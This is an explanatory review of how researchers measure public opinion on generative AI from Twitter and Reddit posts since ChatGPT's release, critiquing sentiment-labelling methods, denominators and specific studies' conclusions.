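# Public Opinion on Generative AI in Social Media Posts since ChatGPT

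## How do researchers turn posts into a measure of opinion?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. It became widely discussed after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes prose and computer code. Researchers have since collected millions of posts from Twitter, Reddit, Chinese networks and other platforms to learn whether people are excited or worried about the technology. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) reviews this work and finds that the reported mood varies with the platform, the period, the community and the way of measuring. The studies therefore disagree partly because people's opinions differ and partly because researchers measure them differently.

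OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview to gather feedback, and warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. According to an account reposted by the blogger Willison (2023), the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT reached a million in five days. Anyone could try the chatbot for free and paste its reply into a post, which probably explains why so much of the reaction happened in public. Still, that reaction came from people who try new software and write about it. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* that by May 2023 most Americans had heard of ChatGPT but only a limited number had used it.

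Researchers were already measuring opinion about AI from posts before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had paid workers rate AI passages from 30 years of the New York Times and found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. They then trained a classifier on those passages, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found the same rise in fears of losing control of AI as in the Times. Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017), in *Tweeting AI*, studied tweets about AI from February 2017 and found that both general users and experts were mostly positive, though the experts used more negative language.

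### Collecting the posts

Researchers first choose a platform and a rule for which posts to include. Qi and colleagues, whose procedure is fairly typical, chose Reddit, a site made up of communities called subreddits, each with a name that starts with r/. They drew up 14 search terms, from "ChatGPT" and "Midjourney" (an image generator) to plain "AI", and used Reddit's interface for programmers to download comments written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. This produced a keyword sample, a collection of posts chosen because they contain listed words. A keyword sample misses comments that refer to a tool only as "that chatbot". It also includes irrelevant posts, because "bard" can mean a poet as well as a former Google product, and "GPT" can also mean a way of partitioning a hard disk.

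Rahimzadeh and colleagues instead picked 20 subreddits devoted to particular AI companies and products and collected every post from October 2022 to December 2025. This method catches complaints that never name the product, but the posts come from people who chose to join a forum about it.

A finding can also reverse when researchers change whom they count. In the first version of *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) used 30 "AI influencers" from an IBM list as their experts. About 63% of general users' tweets got at least one retweet, against 35% of the experts' tweets, so general users seemed to spread information faster. The later version, by Manikonda and Kambhampati, counted 9,851 accounts as experts. This time the figures were 69% for general users and 72% for experts, so experts seemed to spread information faster.

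Researchers then clean the data. Qi and colleagues looked for repeated patterns to remove bots and duplicates, which left 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits. Cleaning can remove most of a dataset. Manikonda and Kambhampati started with 2.3 million tweets and kept 0.2 million. Rahimzadeh and colleagues started with 849,603 posts and kept 668,063, dropping the rest because users or moderators had taken them down. These removals can affect the results. Removing reposts makes sense when counting separate opinions, but not when measuring attention. Moderators may also remove the angriest posts first.

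### Labelling tone and finding topics

Researchers then label each post's sentiment, meaning whether its tone is positive, neutral or negative, regardless of what the tone is about. The oldest tools are word lists. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) is the best-known one for social media. It gives each word a score and adjusts the total using five rules of grammar and punctuation. On tweets, it reached an accuracy score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. A word list takes little computing power and anyone can inspect it, but it accounts for little context. For example, it could label "I would love to see this thing switched off" as positive because of the word "love".

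To train a classifier, people label a sample of posts, and a program learns from those labels and applies them to the rest. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, used crowd workers' labels in this way to cover 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits. They measured trust and distrust rather than sentiment. The approach is attractive because researchers can decide what the labels mean, but it requires people to read a lot of posts.

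Zero-shot labelling avoids most of that reading by giving a language model written instructions and no training examples. Qi and colleagues sent their comments to GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, with its randomness setting at zero, and searched each reply for the words "positive", "neutral" or "negative". But in *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained for the task beat zero-shot models at sorting Reddit comments that respond to misinformation.

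To find out what the posts are about, most studies use a topic model, a method that groups texts by the words or meanings they share. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of word probabilities, and searches for the topics that best account for which words turn up together. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, took another route:

1. A language model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
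2. A clustering program groups the neighbours.
3. A formula scores the words in each group, with high scores for words that are common there and rare elsewhere.

Both methods produce groups of posts, each with a list of words, and a person decides what to call each group. Qi and colleagues got 232 topics, of which the ten largest held 29% of the comments. Few would dispute the label "AI and Job Automation" for a list that began "job, replace, worker, automate". But another reader might well have chosen a different label than "The Potential Impact of AI on Society" for "life, technology, potential, individual, world". The words under a label are therefore worth checking when a study reports that some worry is a leading topic.

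A post can also cover more than one topic. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) allowed several topic labels per post and found that 31% of posts covered more than one topic. A method that assigns each post a single topic misses this overlap. Rahimzadeh and colleagues avoided topic models partly because the output needs so much interpretation afterwards. Instead, they had a language model propose themes with written criteria for inclusion, merged the 4,979 proposed themes into 236, and let a post match more than one.

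### Checking the labels against people

Before trusting the labels, careful researchers compare some of them with human judgement. Two people first label the same posts independently, because a machine can hardly be right about a distinction that people cannot draw. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who guessed would still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

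Po is the share of posts on which the labellers agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is excluded. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose each labeller calls 50% of posts neutral, 30% positive and 20% negative. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, or 38%, of the posts. If they actually agree on 77%, kappa is (0.77 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.63. Qi and colleagues reported the same value for the two researchers who labelled 200 of their comments.

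The F1 score then compares the machine with the human labels. It combines precision (P), the share of the machine's hits that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a collection has 200 truly negative posts and a classifier marks 220 as negative, 147 of them correctly, its precision is 67% (147/220), its recall is 73.5% (147/200), and its F1 is 0.70. With three categories, researchers usually calculate a score for each and average them. Qi and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.70 for GPT-3.5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues, using a newer pipeline, reported 0.82 on 150 posts, after three annotators had reached 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for more than two people.

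These checks cover a small share of the posts in each collection, but many researchers call for less checking. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. A large fraction recommended the practice without rigorous validation, and only four warned that wrong labels could change a study's statistical conclusions.

### Attention, sentiment, stance and opinion

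Suppose the labels are perfect. It is still easy to misread what they measure, because studies often run together four separate quantities.

Attention is how much people post about something. Fast and Horvitz measured it as the share of all New York Times articles that mentioned AI. A topic's prevalence, its share of all posts in a collection, also measures attention, not approval or alarm. In the Reddit data of Qi and colleagues, games and strategy drew 1,424 comments and job automation drew 581, but that probably doesn't mean these users worried more about games than about unemployment.

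Sentiment is the tone, as above. Stance is the author's position for or against a named thing, and the two can point in opposite directions. "Heartbroken that my school has banned ChatGPT" is negative in tone and favourable to ChatGPT. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, write the difference as two functions:

Sentiment(T) = {positive, negative, neutral}

Stance(T, U | G) = {favor, against, none}

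Researchers can judge a post's sentiment from its text alone, but to judge its stance they must also name a target. The post may not mention that target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up, from which a reader can infer that the person who wrote it has a poor view of Donald Trump.

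Mohammad and colleagues had people label more than 4,000 tweets for sentiment (tone) and stance (position), and Aldayel and Magdy used those labels to study how much the two differ. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive in tone, yet 63% opposed atheism. Of those about climate change, 50% were negative, yet 59% agreed that it was a real concern. The overall association between sentiment and stance was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. These tweets were about contentious public issues, whereas in product reviews tone and position usually match. Posts about ChatGPT include both kinds of writing, so sentiment and stance are likely to match closely in posts like "it fixed my code" and to differ more in arguments about copyright or regulation. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reduced the mismatch by asking for the sentiment toward the model named in a post, rather than the tone of the whole post.

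The "none" in the second formula can cover both neutral posts and posts whose position the reader cannot determine. Fewer than 1% of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected gave evidence of a neutral position, and the second case was far more common. A large neutral share in a study of ChatGPT posts is therefore poor evidence that much of the public is undecided.

Opinion in a population is measured as a share of people, such as the share of American adults who would call themselves worried. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) divides the possible errors into errors of measurement, where the label does not capture the attitude, and errors of representation, where the people behind the posts do not match the population. A survey asks each respondent the same question once, whereas people post unprompted and one person may write fifty posts. In the data of Qi and colleagues,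 249 accounts wrote the 1,227 comments from r/aiwars, about five each, while the average in r/technology was 1.3. Counting comments therefore gives the average r/aiwars account nearly four times the weight of the average r/technology account. Reddit users as a whole may also differ from the population.

### One dataset, three summaries

Finally, researchers choose how to word the result. For example, a hypothetical collection of 1,000 posts might contain 500 neutral, 300 positive and 200 negative posts.

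| Summary | Calculation | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the posts are neutral | 500 / 1,000 | Indifference |
| 60% of posts with a sentiment are positive | 300 / (300 + 200) | Enthusiasm |
| 70% of posts are not positive | (500 + 200) / 1,000 | Doubt |

Suppose 30% of posts are positive, 50% are neutral and 20% are negative. A study could correctly report that 60% of posts are positive if it excludes neutral posts, that 70% are not positive, or that 80% are not negative. Readers need the counts of positive, neutral and negative posts to convert one summary into another, or to compare two studies that treat neutral posts differently.

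The result also depends on how labellers define neutral, so it can change even when opinions don't. If a stricter labeller moves 100 mildly pleased posts from positive to neutral, the counts become 600 neutral, 200 positive and 200 negative, and the 60% positive majority among non-neutral posts becomes a tie.

Qi and colleagues used yet another denominator when they broke the data down by topic. They divided the positive comments on each topic by all the positive comments in their collection, and did the same for the negative ones. Suppose one topic in the invented collection has 60 positive and 50 negative posts. It accounts for 20% of all positive posts (60 of 300) and 25% of all negative posts (50 of 200). The topic appears more negative than positive on a chart of those percentages, even though most of its posts with a sentiment are positive.

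## Did Twitter users greet ChatGPT with excitement or with worry?

Most counts of tweets from ChatGPT's first months found more positive posts than negative ones, with a large neutral group. One dataset that several researchers have reused shows the opposite, with about half of its tweets marked negative, probably because of how they were labelled. Worry is harder to measure than excitement, because a negative tweet might be about losing a job, a wrong answer or a website outage.

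### The first days and the following months

Fütterer, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in education*, made the largest collection. They downloaded tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between 30 November 2022 and 31 January 2023, and the conversations around them. After removing bots and spam, they had 16.7 million tweets from 5.5 million accounts. By the end of January, people were posting over 550,000 of these a day. For comparison, they cite a count of 660,000 #BlackLivesMatter tweets over most of 2014. About 73% of the ChatGPT tweets were in English.

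They scored the English tweets with VADER, the word list described earlier. Almost all the tweets from the very first days scored positive. The daily shares then drifted towards 40% positive, 30% neutral and 30% negative, although positive tweets remained the largest group on every day of the two months. Fütterer and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Users may have become more reflective as they ran into the chatbot's faults, or a more varied crowd, including sceptics, may have joined early adopters who were still as keen as ever. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same accounts over time, rather than comparing daily shares.

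*Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) covered a longer period, from 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023, when changes to Twitter's data access ended the collection early. Its data came from a public set of 462,980 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT. Removing duplicates, advertising and the most active 1% of accounts left 314,645 tweets, of which 35% were positive, 46% neutral and 19% negative. The negative share fell from 21.8% in December to 13.9% in June.

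These two trends can both be right, even though the mood worsens in one and improves in the other, because the tweets that Koonchanok and colleagues used start five days after the release and miss most of the initial praise. Together, the results are consistent with near-universal enthusiasm giving way within days to a mixed response, after which negative tweets slowly became less common. As the negative share fell, the neutral share grew by 5.6 percentage points and the positive share by only 2.2. People were complaining less, or sharing more news and tips, but they weren't becoming much more enthusiastic.

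The exact percentages are less certain than the overall direction of sentiment. Koonchanok and colleagues labelled 1,000 of their tweets by hand and tested three programs against those labels. VADER's recall, averaged over the three categories, was 51%, compared with 33% for random guessing. XLM-T, the language model they chose, reached 68%. Even XLM-T marked too many tweets as positive and too few as negative, so the true negative share in their collection was probably above 19%.

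### What people praised and what bothered them

Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, looked at the content of the discussion instead of calculating an overall balance. They collected 4,251,662 English tweets from 1 December 2022 to 1 March 2023 and searched for days when mentions rose well above the low points before and after. Six days passed their threshold. For each, they read the 100 most-liked tweets and a selection of the replies and retweets.

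The first peak in tweets about ChatGPT came when it passed a million users. Some users were excited about using it for creative work, while others complained that it stated falsehoods with confidence. Later peaks were about ways to save time at work, students' essays and exams, and political, racial and religious bias in the answers. On one day, many users asked the chatbot to solve moral dilemmas, such as whether to let one person die to save five.

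Ng and Chow also listed the most frequent phrases of each week. The positive ones included "huge breakthrough", "insanely useful" and "free employee". The negative ones included "simple mistakes", "stolen artwork", "political bias" and "outsourced kenyan workers", which refers to the people who had labelled data for OpenAI. Most of these complaints are about how ChatGPT behaved or how OpenAI made it. Only a few, such as "5th-gen warfare tools", point to a wider danger. Because the lists count retweets as well as original posts, they measure attention more than opinion.

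Explicit talk of job loss was also rare, even though the fear featured prominently in the press. Fütterer and colleagues sorted about a million English tweets by topic and found that 0.74% were about job loss, compared with 1.05% about making money with ChatGPT. Tweets on other topics, such as programming or art, probably also included some worry about work.

Education was much larger, at 8.3%, and it shows how a news event can change the tone. Positive tweets were the largest group in this topic every day until 5 January 2023, around the time New York City's public schools banned ChatGPT from their networks and devices. Negative tweets outnumbered positive ones for the first time that day, and which of the two was larger changed repeatedly afterwards. Among tweets about bans in schools and universities, 44% were negative and 31% positive.

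Not all of that 44% should be read as hostility to ChatGPT. One of the typical tweets that Fütterer and colleagues composed for this topic calls New York's ban short-sighted. The most negative education topic, at 72%, was whether ChatGPT could reproduce students' papers. Many of those tweets sound unimpressed rather than alarmed, dismissing ChatGPT's essays as formulaic and uncreative.

Koonchanok and colleagues found a similar pattern. Tweets about education, marketing, healthcare, writing and art leaned positive, while those about cybersecurity, jobs and lawyers leaned negative. Lawyers were the only topic on which positive tweets became rarer and negative ones more common after the first 12 weeks. However, the topic model assigned no topic to 49% of the tweets, so these results cover only about half of the collection.

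### Which occupations were more positive than usual

A tweet's tone depends partly on who writes it. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) tried to account for this by comparing what people wrote about generative AI with what people in the same occupation usually write. They collected 3.07 million tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 about ChatGPT, Midjourney, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and similar tools. They searched users' profiles for job titles and kept the 30 most common occupations.

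Their classifier estimates how likely a tweet is to be positive, neutral or negative. They turned this into one number:

score = probability of positive − probability of negative

A tweet with a 60% chance of being positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative scores 0.5. The researchers averaged each person's scores before averaging across people, so somebody who tweeted 200 times counted the same as somebody who tweeted once. They also calculated the same average for each occupation from a random sample of all English tweets.

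Most of the 30 occupations tweeted more positively about the AI tools than about other subjects. Lawyers, product managers, data scientists, scientists and traders were among the most positive relative to their usual tone. The comparison with usual tone is useful for lawyers because their ordinary tweets are less positive than most people's, so even a middling score for their tweets about AI could reflect a favourable reaction.

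Illustrators, streamers, artists and writers were the most negative groups, with illustrators the most negative by a wide margin. Illustrators and other artists tweeted largely about copyright and about companies training image generators on their work without consent. One user described the datasets behind the image generator Stable Diffusion as "based on art theft". This group would barely affect an average over all users, even though its complaint was specific and strongly felt.

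The ordinary tweets set a fairly low baseline, because people use Twitter to argue about politics and complain about train delays. Many new products would probably score higher. A score above that baseline shows that people wrote about AI tools more cheerfully than about other things, but they may still have been worried.

Miyazaki and colleagues also compared each occupation's sentiment with published estimates of how closely its tasks relate to what AI can do. Estimates based on a survey had a correlation of 0.71 with sentiment, which suggests that the more exposed occupations were happier about AI. But when the researchers left out illustrators, the correlation dropped to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Estimates based on patents had a correlation of only 0.26. The researchers suggest that familiarity reduces fear. Another possible explanation is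 that data scientists and product managers expected to gain from the technology.

### Cryptocurrency promotion in tweets about AI

Miyazaki and colleagues then examined whether ChatGPT had changed how people talked about AI in general, using a different collection of 855,589 tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence from a random sample covering May 2020 to April 2023. The number of people using these hashtags rose rapidly after ChatGPT's release, and average sentiment jumped in early 2023. These changes alone don't show that the public had warmed to AI.

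When Miyazaki and colleagues split the tweets into six topics, only cryptocurrency showed a sharp change in sentiment. Its share of the tweets had also risen steeply in late 2022. Before ChatGPT, the words most typical of tweets about AI were "data", "technology" and "datascience". Afterwards, apart from the names of AI tools, they included "openai", "memecoins" (joke currencies that people trade) and "binance" (a cryptocurrency exchange). Miyazaki and colleagues compare this to hashtag hijacking, in which people attach a popular hashtag to an unrelated message so that more users see it.

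Promotion of this kind can make average sentiment more positive without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a collection has 1,000 tweets about AI, of which 300 are positive, 400 neutral and 300 negative. If promoters add 200 positive tweets about a new coin and tag them #AI, the positive share rises from 30% to 42% and the negative share falls from 30% to 25%.

A second test gave a similar result. Miyazaki and colleagues took 100 accounts from each occupation and compared their tweets about AI in the 60 days before and after they first mentioned a generative AI tool. The accounts tweeted about AI more afterwards, but their average sentiment didn't change. Three occupations did show a significant rise in sentiment, surprisingly including illustrators. With 30 occupations, one or two such results would be likely by chance, so I wouldn't put much weight on this finding.

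Promotion probably doesn't fully explain why positive tweets outnumbered negative ones. Fütterer and colleagues removed clusters of cryptocurrency spam before counting, and Koonchanok and colleagues used keywords to filter out cryptocurrency and sales advertisements. Positive tweets still led in both collections, by almost two to one in the second. The filters were imperfect, since cryptocurrency remained the most common topic among tweeters in business and finance. They also covered only some kinds of promotion. On one of the peak days that Ng and Chow studied, technology accounts and bots were promoting guides and crash courses on writing prompts, and such posts tend to be upbeat too.

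### What a closer reading found

Heaton, Clos and colleagues (2024), in *The ChatGPT bot is causing panic now*, examined whether the panic others had described was present on Twitter. They collected 88,058 English tweets from 30 November 2022 to 6 March 2023. Because a search for "ChatGPT" alone returned too many tweets, they used narrower phrases such as "chatgpt model" and "chatgpt algorithm", which probably favoured people interested in how the system works. They analysed the tweets with a topic model, the sentiment tool VADER, and EmoLex, a word list that links English words to eight emotions, and then read a sample themselves.

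The weekly average VADER sentiment score stayed between 0.21 and 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0.05 or higher counts as positive. It was lowest in the week of 1 February 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription. That week, the share of tweets that EmoLex marked as fear rose from 22% to 30%, and the share marked as trust fell from 54% to 41%. The timing suggests a reaction to the price, but users also complained that week about inaccurate answers, bias and the site always being unavailable.

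Two reviewers labelled 140 tweets, ten from each week. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78 for sentiment and 0.79 for emotion. Yet their labels matched VADER's sentiment labels on only 50% of the tweets and EmoLex's emotion labels on only 29%. EmoLex could mislabel a tweet as trusting because it contained the word "trustworthy", even when the word before it was "not". It may also have labelled a joke about ChatGPT opening a portal to Hell as fearful.

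Heaton and colleagues read a sample of 140 tweets and found very few that expressed real fear. Most of the apparent anger was frustration with outages. Their reading supports the view that panic was uncommon in these conversations more convincingly than the emotion scores do, but such a small sample could easily have missed a worried minority. They also found that cryptocurrency tweets surged at the end of the period and that the emotion EmoLex labels anticipation rose with them, partly because people were tweeting about when to buy.

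### Why one dataset came out mostly negative

Touhami Chahdi, Abbou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Global Attitudes Towards ChatGPT via Ensemble Learning on X (Twitter)*, reported a very different balance. Of the 219,293 tweets they analyzed, 49% were negative, 26% positive and 25% neutral. They concluded that AI clearly needed greater public acceptance.

These percentages come from the labels "good", "bad" and "neutral", which were already attached to the tweets when the researchers downloaded them from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. The researchers then trained several programs to predict the labels, and the best was right 86% of the time. That figure measures how well the program reproduced the labels, and a program trained on wrong labels will learn to repeat the mistakes. The researchers also duplicated positive and neutral tweets before dividing the data into training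 and test sets. Copies of the same tweet could therefore end up in both, which would make the program look more accurate than it was.

Sabir, Ali and Aljabery (2024), in *ChatGPT Tweets Sentiment Analysis Using Machine Learning and Data Classification*, used the same dataset and counted 107,796 negative tweets and 56,012 positive ones. They dropped the neutral tweets, and their best program was 96% accurate. Their count doesn't independently confirm the negative result, because it relies on the same labels.

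A program seems to have assigned those labels. *Sentiment analysis of Tweets on ChatGPT*, a university course page by Coretta, describes the Kaggle tweets as "coded by a sentiment analysis". A labelled file of about 219,000 ChatGPT tweets on Hugging Face, another site for sharing datasets, appears to be the same collection, and many of its labels are hard to defend. The tweets labelled negative include one asking which dataset ChatGPT was trained on, one linking to "a bloomberg article about chatgpt written by chatgpt", and one whose writer claims to be obsessed with ChatGPT and Midjourney. A tweet saying ChatGPT is "about to leave us all unemployed lmao" is labelled positive.

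In *The Use of Machine Learning Classifiers to Evaluate the Sentiment Categories*, Addo, Akpatsa and colleagues (2026) labelled 219,294 tweets with VADER, and only 18% came out negative. Sabir and colleagues report exactly the same number of tweets, but Addo, Akpatsa and colleagues describe theirs as what remained of a different Kaggle collection after cleaning.

| Study | Period | Tweets | Source of labels | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
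|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fütterer and colleagues | Nov 2022 – Jan 2023 | 16.7 million collected | VADER | about 40% after the first days | about 30% | about 30% |
| Koonchanok and colleagues | Dec 2022 – Jun 2023 | 314,645 | XLM-T | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Addo and colleagues | Nov 2022 – Apr 2023 | 219,294 | VADER | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Touhami Chahdi and colleagues | One month | 219,293 | Supplied with the dataset | 26% | 25% | 49% |

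Timing does not explain the conflict well. Touhami Chahdi and colleagues say their tweets come from a more mature stage of the discussion, but Sabir and colleagues print examples from the dataset that include announcements of ChatGPT's launch. If the collection covers one month and includes the launch, most of it comes from December 2022. Fütterer and colleagues found that positive tweets outnumbered negative ones on every day of that month, and Koonchanok and colleagues found that 22% of December's tweets were negative.

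The labels are the most plausible cause of the gap, especially since so many neutral questions and headlines seem to have been labelled negative. Differences in search terms and spam removal could explain part of it, but a filter would have to remove an enormous number of negative tweets to turn 49% into about 20%, and the other studies' filters mainly targeted promotion, which is usually positive. Hand-labelling a few hundred randomly chosen tweets from the dataset could test whether the labels are wrong. Until then, the 49% is weak evidence that Twitter users were mostly worried.

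## Which communities were hopeful and which were worried?

On Reddit, people writing about what they could do with generative AI were generally more positive than people writing about jobs, art or the companies behind the technology. Teachers and students were both often negative. Many teachers objected to AI-written homework, and many students objected to false accusations of cheating. On Twitter, most people who took a side on ChatGPT in health care welcomed it, though they disagreed about using it for mental health support.

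### What Reddit users praised and criticized

Qi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using comments from 388 subreddits in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Their results show which topics and communities were more positive than others, but not whether Reddit as a whole was hopeful, because they didn't publish the total numbers of positive and negative comments.

Sixteen of the 232 topics were groups of leftover comments, and the researchers moved each of these comments to the topic that best matched its content. The table lists the ten largest topics and shows whether each made up a larger share of the positive or the negative comments. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could handle most intellectual tasks as well as a person.

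| Topic | Comments | Larger share of |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and intelligence of AI | 1,488 | Negative comments |
| Gaming and strategy | 1,424 | Positive comments |
| AI models and prompt engineering | 1,150 | Positive comments |
| OpenAI and the AI industry | 1,112 | Negative comments |
| GPT models and applications | 965 | Positive comments |
| Potential impact of AI on society | 893 | Positive comments |
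| Training of large language models | 771 | Negative comments |
| Art and creativity | 745 | Negative comments |
| AGI and GPT models | 701 | Positive comments |
| AI and job automation | 581 | Negative comments |

The last column compares shares, as explained earlier, so a topic marked "Negative comments" could still have had more positive comments than negative ones.

The ranking by size is also less reliable than it looks. The ten topics contain only 29% of the comments, and the other 222 topics average about 108 comments each. Four of the ten are about how language models work or how to use them, and together they have 3,587 comments, more than twice as many as consciousness, the top-ranked topic.

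The example comments help explain the negative topics. In the consciousness topic, one user argued that GPT-4 rearranges words without understanding them and called AI "just another marketing buzzword". This user was unimpressed rather than afraid. In the art topic, another user complained that companies had trained image generators on "stolen and uncredited art". Illustrators on Twitter made a similar complaint. Qi and colleagues also mention that privacy and security recurred in the negative comments.

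A topic's overall leaning can hide very different views. In the example post on job automation, the user expected people to keep inventing new jobs. Posts about AI's impact on society leaned positive, but while one user liked the idea of testing drugs with AI, another thought AI meant "the end of reliably documented events".

The positive result for gaming may be partly a mistake. The topic's top words included "play", "win" and "start", and it was especially common in r/wallstreetbets, a forum for speculative share traders. Traders there call their bets "plays", so some of these comments were probably about making money from AI shares rather than games.

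Five subreddits made up a larger share of the positive comments: r/singularity, r/ArtificialInteligence (the misspelling is part of its name), r/OpenAI, r/ChatGPT and r/wallstreetbets. Another five made up a larger share of the negative ones: r/technology, r/Futurology, r/aiwars, r/artificial and r/slatestarcodex. r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI may have leaned positive because people who like a product are more likely to join a forum about it. But interest in AI doesn't explain the whole pattern, because r/artificial and r/ArtificialInteligence cover almost the same subject and leaned in opposite directions.

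### Were technology communities more polarized?

Qi and colleagues also concluded that technology communities were more polarized about AI than other communities. Their evidence for this is weak.

They classified the ten subreddits with the most comments by name and description. Seven counted as technology communities: r/singularity, r/technology, r/ArtificialInteligence, r/artificial, r/aiwars, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT. These had 15,514 comments in total. The other three, r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, had 3,250 in total.

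They then scored the comments with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in fixed categories. Its tone categories cover positive and negative wording in general, while its emotion categories cover only words that name or strongly imply a feeling. For each category, the researchers fitted this regression:

score = α₀ + α₁ × Tech + ε

Tech is 1 for a comment from a technology subreddit and 0 otherwise, and ε is the part of the score that the group doesn't explain. With only one yes-or-no variable, α₁ is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

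| Category | Difference (α₁) | Standard error | Reported significance | p-value corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.173 | 0.063 | p < 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Negative tone | −0.016 | 0.052 | None | 1.00 |
| Positive emotion | 0.056 | 0.028 | p < 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Negative emotion | 0.102 | 0.030 | p < 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Prosocial words | 0.063 | 0.029 | p < 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Conflict | 0.015 | 0.021 | None | 1.00 |

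The claim of polarization relies on technology communities scoring higher on both positive and negative emotion words. The negative result is fairly strong, but the positive one passes only the loosest of the three significance thresholds, p < 0.1. Many researchers would require p < 0.05.

The evidence on positive emotion may be even weaker than Qi and colleagues report. They say they used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests because running many tests turns up some differences by chance. The coefficient for positive emotion is about two standard errors from zero, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.046. Doubling it gives 0.09, just under their threshold, and all of their reported significance levels are consistent with a correction for two tests. But the table contains six tests, and multiplying by six gives 0.28, which is above the threshold.

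The differences are also tiny. If the scores are percentages of a text's words, as LIWC normally reports them, technology comments had roughly one extra positive emotion word in every 1,800 words and one extra negative emotion word in every 1,000.

A more basic problem is that higher averages for both kinds of emotion don't show that a community is divided. Suppose two forums have 100 comments each. In one, every comment contains one positive and one negative emotion word, as in "I love it, but it scares me". In the other, 50 comments contain two positive words and 50 contain two negative words. Both forums average one positive and one negative word per comment, so the regression can't distinguish them, even though only the second has two opposing camps.

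In the tone rows, by contrast, technology communities used more positive wording and about the same amount of negative wording, which Qi and colleagues read as greater optimism. Together, the six rows suggest that people in technology forums wrote slightly more emotionally and perhaps slightly more favourably. The researchers could have tested for polarization with the sentiment labels they already had, since a polarized community should have more positive comments, more negative comments and fewer neutral ones.

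The sorting of subreddits is also debatable. The technology group includes r/aiwars, where members argue about AI and art was the main topic, but not r/Futurology, where members discuss future technology. Removing r/Futurology from the comparison group would leave 1,752 comments, 62% of them from r/wallstreetbets. r/singularity supplied 44% of the technology group's comments, so the result may partly describe one unusual forum.

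A 2024 press release from the University of Rochester said that the technology community was more divided than "the general public". But the comparison group was people who chose to write about AI in three forums, one each for share traders, people interested in the future and readers of a blog that often discusses AI. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, suggested in the release that people in technology communities hold stronger views because they know more about the subject. That may be true, but the researchers didn't measure how much people knew.

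### A Reddit study with a positive majority

In *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) classified 61.6% of nearly 24,000 posts and comments as positive, 20.8% as negative and 17.6% as neutral. They concluded that people generally had a positive attitude towards ChatGPT.

However, the search terms were "GPT3", "GPT3.5" and "GPT4" rather than "ChatGPT". People who write "GPT3.5" are probably comparing versions or building software with them. The search would often miss complaints about ChatGPT from parents or teachers. The collection also starts in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

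Some of the text probably came from bots. The example post that Xu and colleagues print is by AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic moderation tool. The top words in one of their seven topics are "bot, please, prompt, link, open, questions, amp, message, action, free". They interpret this topic as users asking for technical help, but the words could also come from the notice that many Reddit bots add to their messages, which identifies them as bots and tells people where to send questions. "Bot" was also the most frequent word they listed for positive entries, with 2,385 uses. Sentiment word lists often treat "please" and "free" as positive, so a standard notice could count as praise for ChatGPT.

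Ordinary comments can cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues cite the frequent use of "like" as a sign of approval, but people also use the word for comparisons, as in "a tool like this". Their sentiment score combined two such tools, 60% VADER and 40% TextBlob, which doesn't help when both misclassify a word in the same way.

Xu and colleagues also counted positive and negative entries for each day from January to August 2023, treating every score above zero as positive and all others, including neutral ones, as negative. Positive entries still outnumbered negative ones on most days. One day in May had more than 300 entries counted as negative, though some may have been neutral. They attribute these entries to frustration that many users couldn't yet get the new features.

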